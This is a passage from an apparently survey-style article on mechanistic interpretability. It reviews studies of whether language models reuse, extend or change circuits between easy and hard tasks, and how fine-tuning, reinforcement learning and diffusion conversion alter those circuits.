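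The model might therefore still use two distinct mechanisms that overlap. For example, the three-person circuit might include enough of the two-person mechanism to get the easier sentences right, while the model handles the harder sentences mainly with other components.

A third possibility is that one of the circuits is a poor description of the mechanism. In Qwen, the circuit for three boxes scored 0.41 on its own prompts, while the circuits for two boxes and for four to eight boxes all scored at least 0.82 on those prompts. Every pair that includes the three-box circuit therefore shows one-way transfer, but the most likely reason is that the extraction of that circuit went badly.

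The test also fails a circuit only when its score is too low. Qwen's eight-box circuit scored 1.98 on two-box prompts, so its preference for the right answer, measured relative to the disabled model, was about twice as strong as the full model's. This counts as a successful transfer, although a circuit that overshoots by so much does not closely reproduce the model's behaviour. Some of the 86 one-way pairs may therefore have nothing to do with a change of mechanism.

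### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Rai and colleagues extracted a circuit from a mixture of addition and box questions. It was faithful on both, although it combined two mechanisms. This can happen because the extraction algorithm averages each connection's score over all the examples. Suppose one set of connections matters only for addition and another only for box questions. In an even mixture, each connection's average score falls by about half, but both sets can still rank in the top 5 per cent.

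Of this circuit's connections, 28 per cent also appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit and 55 per cent only in the box circuit. Just 2 per cent were new. GPT-2 small provided an even clearer case. Its circuit for repeated sequences scored −0.47 on the sentences about Mary and John, while a circuit from an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both.

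Even when the sentences about Mary and John made up only 30 per cent of the examples, the mixed circuit was 88 per cent as faithful on them as a circuit found on those sentences alone. A minority of hard problems in a mostly easy set could therefore hide a change of mechanism. With a cruder way of scoring connections, the effect did not appear in two of nine mixtures.

To avoid merging different mechanisms into one circuit, Rai and colleagues grouped the examples by their highest-scoring connections, then extracted a circuit from each group. When they specified the number of groups in advance, the grouping largely separated the two versions in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can therefore help locate large differences, but is less useful for the subtler changes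 that extension might produce.

### Different connections, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the copying task mentioned earlier, with common and rare words. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target next. The researchers drew the words from one of four frequency bands, matched for word length, or from a mixture of all four, which made five conditions. They extracted three circuits for each condition, using new examples each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

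Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, the average overlap was only 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band, and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from repeating the extraction, although word frequency also had a small but statistically reliable effect.

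The overlap figures from Rai and colleagues are just as hard to interpret. Two circuits extracted from separate halves of the same version's examples overlapped by 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

One reason for low overlap is that a model can have several routes for the same information. The algorithm that Bayat Makou and colleagues used removes a connection if the output barely changes without it. If either of two routes is enough, the algorithm can remove one but must then keep the other. Small differences between examples can determine which route it keeps.

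Looking only at connections common to every circuit would then hide a shared mechanism. In the largest model, the connections that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Those that appeared in at least three of the five recovered at least 99 per cent, both in that model and in every other model above 70 million parameters. The smallest model's accuracy on the task was too low for a stable estimate.

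The researchers also tested whether the remaining differences helped only with a particular frequency band. They took the connections common to all five conditions and added those they had classed as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency (the second figure divided by the first) of 97 per cent. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81 per cent.

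Finally, they replaced the activation vector at a prompt's last token with one from a prompt in another frequency band that had a different target word. In models above 70 million parameters, the output switched to the other prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. However, these figures come from late layers, such as layer 11 of 12 in one model. By then, the vector may already contain the answer, so the exchange could succeed even if the two bands used different mechanisms to produce it. The transfer results are better evidence about the earlier steps.

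Rare words did affect the computation in one way. The model's prediction settled later, 78 to 90 per cent of the way through the layers, compared with 61 to 72 per cent for common words. The circuits showed nearly the same delay as the full models. A harder input can thus use more of the network's depth without any sign of a different mechanism.

A smaller experiment on grammar gave similar results. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Connections that appeared in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Only one model's circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own frequency band, of about 2 percentage points.

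### A case where the mechanisms are known to differ

Finding no difference is informative only if the method can detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that could be solved in two ways and trained ten small transformers on it. The first token of each prompt signalled whether the network should copy a word from earlier in the prompt, as in the main experiment, or ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table memorised during training.

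Seven networks learned both rules. Before extracting any circuits, the researchers disabled groups of components to check that the rules relied on different parts of the network. In six of the seven, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the feed-forward blocks in the same layers did the opposite.

In these six networks, repeated circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, and their transfer efficiency was about −6 per cent. The method can distinguish two mechanisms when they are as separate as copying and memorisation. It is unclear whether it would detect a subtler difference in a large language model, because the researchers designed this task to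 keep the mechanisms apart.

### How the two results fit together

The two studies varied different things. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, so there is little reason for the mechanism to change. A third person, a later box or a letter in place of a name can change which information the model has to find and how it finds it. Rai and colleagues also used transfer tests rather than relying on overlap alone, and Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend such tests for checking whether different circuits use different mechanisms.

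The studies also judged transfer by different standards. Rai and colleagues compared a transferred circuit with the one found directly on the new version, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly compared a circuit's results on new conditions with its results on its own. This can change the conclusion, as one of their additional experiments shows. They removed the ten unrelated words from the copying prompts and extracted new circuits in the 160-million-parameter model. Accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

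| Circuit | On short prompts | On standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| From short prompts | 82.7 | 80.4 |
| From standard prompts | 88.9 | 92.4 |

Each circuit kept more than 96 per cent of its accuracy on the other kind of prompt, which the researchers took as evidence that the circuits share a mechanism. But on standard prompts, the short-prompt circuit scored 12 points lower than the circuit found on those prompts. By the other standard, this would probably count as one-way transfer.

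The main experiment has a similar asymmetry. In the largest model, circuits from the two bands of rarer words reached 92.1 per cent accuracy on the more common words, but circuits from the bands of more common words reached only 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words kept more connections. One-way transfer can therefore occur even when the other tests show no difference in mechanism. Rai and colleagues kept the same share of connections in every circuit, so size cannot explain their results, but differences in circuit quality could have a similar effect.

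The seven pairs whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction are stronger evidence, though the size of the failure varies. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on sentences with letters, against 0.83 for the letter circuit, and the letter circuit also fell clearly short on names. In Qwen, the circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, against 0.98 for the fourth-box circuit, a gap only just large enough to count as a failure. Across the seven pairs, transferred circuits scored between 0.39 and 0.96, while most scores for unrelated tasks were below 0.30. The seven pairs therefore look more like partly different mechanisms than entirely separate ones.

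The threshold for failure also omits how much a circuit's score would vary if the circuit were extracted again. Rai and colleagues estimated only how much it would vary with different test prompts. Because repeated extractions differed so much in the Pythia models, extracting several circuits per version would show which of the smaller shortfalls are real.

### Components, neurons and levels of description

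Whether a mechanism counts as reused also depends on how finely researchers divide the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks with circuits made of individual neurons. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each example, they selected the top 10 per cent of components or neurons, and a task's circuit consisted of those selected for at least half of its examples.

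The median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit was 88.6 per cent when measured in components and 3.9 per cent when measured in neurons. How much a model appears to reuse from one example to the next can therefore depend on which of the two is measured.

High reuse of components is weak evidence of a common mechanism, because the circuits of different tasks also overlapped by 0.56 on average. Disabling a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. These blocks may do general work that almost any text requires, so an easy and a hard problem could share them even if the model solves the two in different ways.

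Neurons were much more task-specific. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit did 29.4 points more damage than disabling another task's. But low neuron reuse does not show that the mechanism changes from one example to the next. In the arithmetic circuits Nikankin and colleagues studied, many neurons respond only to certain ranges of numbers. Two sums with different answers would then use different neurons even if the model combined those neurons in the same way.

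The scoring method also affects which circuit is found. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with a second method. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods had an overlap of only 0.23, less than the overlap between circuits the first method found for different tasks. Researchers who compare an easy-task circuit from one paper with a hard-task circuit from another could therefore mistake a difference in method for a difference in mechanism.

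Even a single component can behave differently when the task changes. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models three facts about which of the points A, B and C were directly linked. One task was to check for a path from A to C through B, which takes two of the facts, and the other was to check for a direct link from A to C, which takes one. The researchers slightly changed an attention head's output and measured how later parts of the network responded. In one model, a head's effect on a later head was more than twice as strong in the direct-link task as in the path task, although both prompts gave the same facts.

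They then edited the activations so that a model instructed to read the first fact would read the second. With this edit, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B gave the second fact's answer on every prompt where the two answers differed. The attention heads they were following also switched to the second fact. The share of one Gemma head's response that depended on the second fact rose by 97 percentage points. A study that only listed important components would have included this head with or without the edit.

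The model may still have used the same mechanism, because a head that retrieves whichever fact the task requires performs the same operation on different information. The heads were also a small part of the change, since restoring either one's original output reversed less than 2 per cent of the shift in the answer. The result does show that researchers need to know what information each component passes on, as well as which components are shared.

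### Comparing an easy and a hard version

These results suggest a procedure for testing whether a model uses the same mechanism on both versions of a task:

1. Extract each circuit several times from new examples. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, or five for models with a billion or more parameters, and keeping only the connections that appear in most of them. This is expensive: their 75 circuits took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors, or roughly ten hours each.

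2. Test transfer in both directions. Compare each result with the target version's own circuit and with the variation between repeated extractions. Disable every connection outside the circuit, because many studies keep all the outputs of any component that the circuit includes. In the largest Pythia model, that practice raised the apparent accuracy of the core common to all conditions by 85 percentage points.

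3. Exchange activations between easy and hard prompts at an intermediate step, before the model has settled on an answer. The new answer should be the one that a shared mechanism predicts.

4. Run the same tests on a control in which the mechanisms are known to differ, to make sure that the method can detect a change. An unrelated task is also useful, because it shows how much overlap to expect from components that the model uses for almost everything.

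Bayat Makou and colleagues carried out versions of all four steps, but mainly to study word frequency. Rai and colleagues tested transfer for the two-person and three-person sentences but did not repeat the extractions or exchange activations, so extension is still the most natural reading of those results, but not the only one.

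## Activity across the whole network as problems get harder

Finding and comparing circuits takes a lot of computing time, and each circuit covers a narrow task with a fixed format. Some researchers instead summarise the activity of the whole network in a few numbers, such as how concentrated it is or how many layers contribute to it. They can do this for thousands of ordinary mathematics or programming problems, but they learn much less about which components produce the answers.

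### Sparser activity on harder problems

Jin and colleagues studied the vector in a model's last layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model starts to answer. They call this vector sparse when a few of its numbers are much larger than the rest. Their main measure is top-k energy:

top-k energy = (sum of squares of the largest k per cent of the numbers) / (sum of squares of all the numbers)

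Suppose a vector consists of 5, −3, 2 and seven 1s. The squares add up to 25 + 9 + 4 + 7 = 45. The largest 10 per cent is the 5, so the top-10% energy is 25/45, or 0.56. If all ten numbers were the same size, it would be 0.1.

The researchers made tasks harder by using math problems with higher difficulty ratings, adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplying background text that contradicted what the model had learned in training, or lengthening the background text from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. On average, the last-layer vector became sparser in all four cases, and the pattern appeared in Qwen and Llama models of various sizes.

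The correlation between difficulty and sparsity looks strongest on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems in five levels. In Qwen2.5-7B, it was above 0.89 in absolute value for each of three sparsity measures. However, these correlations use the average for each level, which hides most of the variation between problems. The researchers also tested the model on 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, which has a finer difficulty scale. The trend was too consistent to be chance (p < 10⁻¹¹⁷), but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce that p-value. For two smaller models on DeepMath, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.27, so difficulty accounted for about 2 and 7 per cent of the variation in sparsity. A single problem's sparsity is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty, even though the trend is clear across a large set.

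The relationship between sparsity and difficulty is also concentrated at the end of the network. Longer background text barely changed sparsity in the middle layers, and in layer 8 of the smallest Qwen model the relationship with difficulty was slightly reversed. Because the next-token scores come directly from the last layer, sparsity there may partly reflect the model's upcoming answer and its confidence in that answer, rather than how it worked the answer out. The model also got fewer problems right on the MATH-500 levels with higher sparsity, which fits either explanation.

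Top-k energy also doesn't depend on which positions in the vector hold the large numbers. If the 5 in the example above moved to another position, the energy would still be 0.56, even if the two positions represented unrelated things. Two different mechanisms could therefore produce the same value.

### Difficulty or unfamiliarity

Jin and colleagues think the pattern comes from familiarity. In their account, training gradually spreads the representation of common inputs over many numbers, but this process remains incomplete for inputs unlike those the model has seen.

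One of their experiments supports this more directly than the mathematics problems do. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B simple questions, such as what colour mangoes are on the inside, after different opening texts. The top-5% energy averaged 0.57 after a true sentence on a related subject, 0.60 after a false one, and 0.76 after a single random word such as "Promotion". A random word adds no reasoning steps, but it makes the prompt unusual. The prompt is also shorter with one word than with a full sentence, which could have contributed to the difference.

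To see how the pattern develops, the researchers trained small transformers from scratch on invented facts, some of which followed from others by rules. The easy test questions repeated facts from training. The medium ones asked for facts implied by rules with at least three steps, and the hard ones for facts implied by rules with one or two steps. The hard questions were harder despite using rules with fewer steps, because those rules often allowed several answers.

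Only the largest of these models, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed the expected order consistently. After 2,500 training steps, its results were as follows, in per cent:

| Test questions | Accuracy | Top-10% energy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 | 45.7 |
| Medium | 63 | 45.9 |
| Hard | 38 | 46.2 |

The differences in energy are much smaller than the changes during training. Over a 5,000-step run, top-10% energy on familiar examples peaked at about 48 per cent, then fell to about 44 per cent while accuracy stayed high. Jin and colleagues interpret the early rise as the model selecting useful features and the later fall as the model spreading information more widely.

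They also prove that a simplified model can go through two such phases. But the proof relies on weight decay, which they did not use in the training run, and it tracks an average over the training examples rather than comparing easy inputs with hard ones. Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but neither the proof nor the small differences in the table establish it.

Sparsity had a modest practical use. When the researchers chose worked examples for the prompt partly by matching their sparsity to that of the new problem, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6 per cent of MATH-500, seven more problems than with an existing way of choosing examples (75.2 per cent).

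### Measuring how deep the computation goes

If a model works through a problem one step after another, problems with more steps should make more use of its later layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this by skipping layers. They chose a point in the answer and skipped one layer for every token up to that point, passing its input on unchanged. They then measured how much this altered what later layers added at the tokens after that point. The average change gives the layer's importance, e, and the depth score is the average layer number weighted by importance:

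d = (1 × e₁ + 2 × e₂ + … + L × e_L) / (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_L)

If a model's four layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4) / 10 = 2. If the importances were 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score would be 3.

The researchers calculated this score for Llama 3.1 70B on mathematics problems at different difficulty levels and on factual questions with different numbers of hops, using 20 random examples for each. The score did not increase with difficulty or number of hops. Smaller Llama models and the Qwen 3 series gave similar results.

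They also examined individual sums by replacing one token's vector at a given layer with an uninformative average. All the numbers in a sum mattered until about the middle of Llama, then stopped mattering at about the same layer. If the model calculated step by step, the numbers used in later steps should have mattered until deeper layers.

In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion with other measures. They estimated the layer at which Qwen2.5 models switch from building up new information to refining what they have. The switch came at roughly the same depth for everyday language questions, school mathematics and competition problems. It came no later in models trained to write long reasoning, which suggests that those models gain from writing more tokens rather than from processing each one more deeply. But the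 estimates were sometimes erratic, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. By one measure, the switch in a small reasoning model came at layer 20 on the language questions, layer 1 on school mathematics and layer 24 on competition problems.

### Why large models may not show a lookup in each layer

These results differ from those for the small networks of Yao and colleagues, which looked up each successive person in deeper layers. Part of the difference may come from the depth score, which counts only effects on later tokens. In those networks, the whole chain of lookups happened at the last token before a one-token answer, and the depth score could miss such a chain. With 20 examples per level, it could also miss a small effect.

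*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses a test that avoids some of these problems. The models read short family stories and answered with a single token naming a relationship. For example, if Michael has a son John, and John has a sister Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories had two to ten hops and no irrelevant sentences.

In several of the larger models tested, including Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to appear a few layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that information about a relationship generally started to move to other tokens in earlier layers when the story was longer. The models therefore used more layers to combine information for longer stories, partly by starting sooner. This pattern is weaker than the one in the small trained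 networks. The order in which the models combined the relationships was largely inconsistent from one model to another, and one of the patching results did not recur with more varied stories.

The pattern became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task. When training could change every weight, answers to longer stories emerged later in the network, especially in larger models. But models trained this way lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. Training only the attention weights preserved both general language ability and performance on those longer stories, but produced a weaker pattern. The researchers suggest that a general model needs some layers for ordinary language, and that a model that already uses all its layers for the story lengths used in training has none left for longer ones.

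Csordás and colleagues also found that networks they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps. These networks used more of their layers on the answer when they did not also have to learn to predict the question. When the researchers trained an existing Llama model further on arithmetic, average measures suggested deeper computation, but in individual examples the change affected little more than the last one or two tokens before the answer. The comparison between the two kinds of training is only suggestive, because the researchers judged the networks trained from scratch by inspecting four examples.

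Another possibility is that general models often fail to carry out the hops at all. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions that required them to follow a link to one of three people and then give that person's birth year. Most stayed near the 33 per cent expected from guessing, even with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. If a model doesn't perform the second lookup, there is no extra depth to measure. Csordás and colleagues chose their examples at random, so their averages may include questions the model couldn't answer.

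More depth might help in such cases. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) reports that trained models could solve more of the harder problems when some layers ran more than once. But it counts a problem as solvable if any tested arrangement of layers gives the right answer, so trying more arrangements also creates more chances of success.

A model could have separate circuits for easy and hard questions in the same layers, so a constant depth score would not show that it reuses the same circuit. Depth can also change without any sign of a different mechanism, as in the copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, where rare words made the model settle on its answer in later layers.

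### Paths through a written solution

Models that write out their reasoning also do more work by producing more tokens. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) asked whether harder problems change anything besides the length of the solution. They compared six models trained for long reasoning with similar models without this training. The test set had 500 problems each from competitive programming, mathematics and Boolean satisfiability (deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together). They estimated each problem's difficulty from the success rates of 32 models.

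At several layers, they recorded the vector at every tenth token of the solution and treated the sequence as a path. The path's directness is the straight-line distance between its ends divided by its length. Someone who walks 3 km east and then 4 km north has covered 7 km but is 5 km from the start, so the directness is 5/7, or 0.71.

Longer paths tend to be less direct even if nothing else changes. In a random walk, directness is roughly 1/√n after n steps, so it falls from 0.1 after 100 steps to 0.05 after 400. Since harder problems lead to longer solutions, their paths would look less direct for this reason alone. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore estimated how directness depends on length in each model, subtracted that part, and correlated the remainder with difficulty. These are the median correlations:

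| Problems | Reasoning models | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Boolean satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Without the correction, the figure for reasoning models on programming was −0.73. Length had not only exaggerated the relationship but reversed its direction.

On programming, harder problems seem to change how reasoning models proceed, as well as how long they take. The difference was already visible in the first tenth of the solution. It was much weaker for mathematics, and for satisfiability both groups of models behaved alike, so it is not a general feature of reasoning-trained models. The size of the effect also depended on how the researchers corrected for length. They also had to decide where the comparison models' reasoning ended, because those models do not mark it.

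A more direct path does not show what the model is doing differently, because the vectors depend on the text being written. A solution that changes plan halfway will trace a different path from one that doesn't. In four of the reasoning models, the relationship between the path and difficulty was associated with changes of strategy and expressions of uncertainty in the text, whereas in Phi-4-Reasoning it was associated with checking. Gjølbye and colleagues also shifted activations along the direction that a probe had linked to difficulty. This did not change the paths in proportion to the size of the shift, so the cause remains unknown.

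### Where answers fail in code reasoning

In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed the correct answer through the layers on a different kind of task. The models read short Python programs and predicted the result, always a single digit, without writing any reasoning. The programs came from six families, each with 4,050 examples.

The researchers applied two tests at every layer. In the first, they used a probe to check whether the digit could be read from the vector at the last token. In the second, they copied that vector into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers run. If these layers produced the right digit, the answer was in a form the model could use. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the average gap between the first layer where the probe succeeded and the first where both tests succeeded was 10.7 layers, or 38 per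 cent of the network. The researchers call this interval "brewing".

On harder programs, the model failed at different stages depending on the program family. With four arithmetic steps instead of two, the share of programs in which a usable answer formed and survived to the output fell from 42.6 to 12.6 per cent. The share in which a usable answer formed but the model then answered wrongly rose from 25.4 to 47.5 per cent. With function calls three levels deep instead of one, successes fell from 61.1 to 2.5 per cent, but the model usually failed earlier. The share in which it never reached a usable answer or settled on a wrong digit rose from 19.1 to 57.4 per cent. In both families, the probe could first read the answer at about the same depth in the network for easy and hard programs.

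With only ten possible digits, either test can succeed by luck at a single layer, but Chen and colleagues' main findings held when they required success at two or three layers in a row. Interventions also support the distinction between the two kinds of failure. When a usable answer had been lost, blending the earlier vector back into a later layer corrected 47.8 per cent of the errors. When the answer had never become usable, taking the vector from the layer where the probe first succeeded and inserting it into the last few layers corrected between 22 and 38 per cent.

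Neither pattern requires a new mechanism. If a model used the same procedure for nested function calls at every depth, it could run out of layers before finishing the deeper ones. Later layers could also spoil a correct arithmetic result while doing what they normally do. The tests show where in the network the failure occurs, but not which operation failed.

### From a change in activity to a mechanism

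Some of the activity that varies with difficulty may have little to do with solving the problem. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026), in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, trained probes to estimate the difficulty of competition mathematics problems from the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, the estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.82 with difficulty ratings based on human success rates. Probes trained in one language also worked well in others, particularly in layers near the middle of the network. *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction* (2025) likewise found that the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the best predictions, although Jin and colleagues saw the clearest change in sparsity in the last layer. Activity inside the model therefore differs between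 easy and hard problems before it has written anything, so a measure of the whole network can change with difficulty even if the model then uses the same mechanism for both.

Researchers have to return to individual components to find out what has changed. Chen and colleagues did this for programs that perform the same calculation either in a loop or as a list of separate instructions. The probe could read the answer at a similar depth in both versions, but the answer became usable less often in the version without a loop. In programs that updated two linked variables, the researchers traced the difference to the feed-forward blocks near the end of the network. Copying the output of two of these blocks from the loop version into the matching run without a loop closed 82.6 per cent of the gap in the score for the correct answer, but corrected only 13 of 70 wrong outputs. Copying a block's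 output from an unrelated program closed 29.5 per cent of the gap and corrected none. The experiment shows which blocks produce much of the loop version's advantage in this model, but not what they calculate.

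## What further training keeps and what it changes

Developers usually make a language model better at hard problems by training it further after pretraining, in which it learns to predict general text. They fine-tune it, which means training it on a narrower set of examples, and often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers. Each stage changes the weights, so a mechanism researchers found at one stage may not be the one the model uses at the next.

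### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through pretraining in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of text. Their most detailed results come from the sentences about Mary and John at the store. In the finished models, some attention heads detect that one name has appeared twice, a second group uses this to reduce later heads' attention to that name, and a third group copies the other name to the output.

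Different heads did these jobs at different points in training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. Other heads took over the copying, and the model's performance stayed about the same.

To check whether the algorithm had survived, the researchers measured the importance of each step as a ratio:

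importance = (damage from disabling the heads for that step) / (damage from disabling everything that could do the same job)

If disabling the steering heads lowers the score for the right name by 3 points, and disabling everything that feeds the name-copying heads lowers it by 5, the steering step's importance is 60 per cent. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed stable in every model with at least 160 million parameters. They were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step.

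A circuit found at one checkpoint could therefore fail at a later one even though the algorithm is the same. But the evidence for a stable algorithm is limited. The researchers derived the ratios from the finished algorithm, so a low ratio would show that the algorithm was absent, but a ratio of 50 per cent doesn't rule out a second mechanism. They also tested only one task, and they expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

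### Fine-tuning an existing circuit

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied what happens to a circuit when fine-tuning improves a skill. They compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions on box questions like those of Rai and colleagues, with seven boxes in each question. Two of the versions, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, were fine-tuned on arithmetic, yet they did much better than Llama-7B on the box questions.

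The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, then ran the same 72 heads in the other models with all other heads disabled. This is a transfer test between models instead of between tasks. The results were as follows, in per cent:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66 | 66 | 100 |
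| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67 | 65 | 97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82 | 73 | 89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82 | 72 | 88 |

Random circuits of the same size got almost nothing right.

They then tested whether the heads did the same job in each model. Suppose the first three boxes hold a document, a pot and a cross, and the question is about the first. The researchers replaced some heads' activations with those from another prompt, which had different objects and labels and asked about the third box. The model should now answer "cross" if those heads carry the right box's position in the list, and something else if they carry its label or contents. Two groups of heads carried mainly position in all four models.

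Finally, the researchers copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B. Replacing only the output of the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning had built an unrelated mechanism, the copied activations would probably not have worked in Llama-7B.

These three tests make a much stronger case for a shared mechanism than circuit overlap would. Fine-tuning did add heads, since the new circuits that Prakash and colleagues extracted from Goat-7B and FLoat-7B had 175, including most of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so this is closer to reusing the mechanism with more components than to extending it with new steps. However, the researchers left every feed-forward block switched on, so the transfer test could not detect changes in those blocks. In addition, Llama-7B could already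 answer two-thirds of the questions before fine-tuning.

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that results like these may not apply to skills a model initially lacks. They fine-tuned models on five kinds of mathematics problem that the models did badly on at first, and extracted circuits at checkpoints during training. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of connections that changed between checkpoints was two to three times the share of components that changed. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires existing components.

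Some of this rewiring is probably noise, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted repeatedly from the same unchanged model share fewer than half of their connections. But noise alone would not explain why the changes shrank as training went on. The measure also counts changed connections without showing what they do, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Wang, Hu and colleagues also found they could approximate the circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 by combining the circuits for the separate operations, which is consistent with the model building the harder calculation from existing parts.

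### Models trained to reason

Later studies compared ordinary models with versions trained to write long solutions. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) examined models trained by distillation, which means imitating a stronger model's written solutions. About two-thirds of the attention heads in the original circuit remained active, as did all the feed-forward blocks, and many new heads became active. Supervised fine-tuning (training on worked solutions) had a similar effect, and most of the new heads lasted to the end of training. Reinforcement learning activated far fewer new heads, and many of those became inactive again as the reward rose and fell.

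Park and colleagues interpret the new heads as additions to the old mechanism. To test this, they disabled a handful of them in two distilled models. These are the scores before and after, in per cent:

| Benchmark | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0 → 26.6 | 40.0 → 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 26.6 → 16.6 | 43.3 → 46.6 |
| GPQA | 18.6 → 17.1 | 35.3 → 35.8 |
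| AMC | 66.2 → 59.0 | 81.9 → 78.3 |

The smaller model got worse on all four benchmarks, but the larger one improved on three. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is a single problem. In the smaller model, disabling heads that belonged only to the original model's circuit lowered scores more on GPQA and AMC than disabling the new heads. The ablations therefore don't show that the new heads perform the harder reasoning.

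Another reason for doubt is that the researchers found the heads by contrasting the typical opening of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the more formal opening of an ordinary model's answer. Some of the new heads may simply produce the less formal style.

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on science questions. The original circuit in Qwen2.5-3B had 297 attention heads. About 52 per cent of these remained in the circuit after supervised fine-tuning, and 68 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning preserves old skills better because it preserves more of the circuits behind them.

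Each circuit contains about half of the model's 576 attention heads, so any two would overlap substantially by chance. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning had roughly 265 heads, and a random selection of that size would include 46 per cent of the original circuit. For the circuit after reinforcement learning, the figure would be 51 per cent. The 52 per cent is barely above chance, while the 68 per cent shows some continuity. The reinforcement learning run started from the fine-tuned model, so the study does not compare the two methods from the same starting point. It covers one model and only its attention heads. It also extracted a new circuit from each version of the model, whereas Prakash and colleagues tested the old circuit directly.

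### Converting a model to diffusion

Ordinary language models write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes, so it can use text on both sides of each blank. Since training one from scratch is expensive, some developers convert an ordinary model into one through further training. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) examines two such conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream-7B and from LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA-7B.

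Two of the four tasks depend mainly on earlier text: the sentences about Mary and John, and naming a year later than one in the prompt. The other two depend more on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as using 3, 5 and 7 to make 22 (3 × 5 + 7). In the infilling task, it fills in a missing phrase in the middle of a passage.

For each model and task, the researchers kept the 1,000 highest-scoring connections, using only examples that both models in a pair got right. They measured the overlap between the two sets and the average layer of the computation, weighted by importance:

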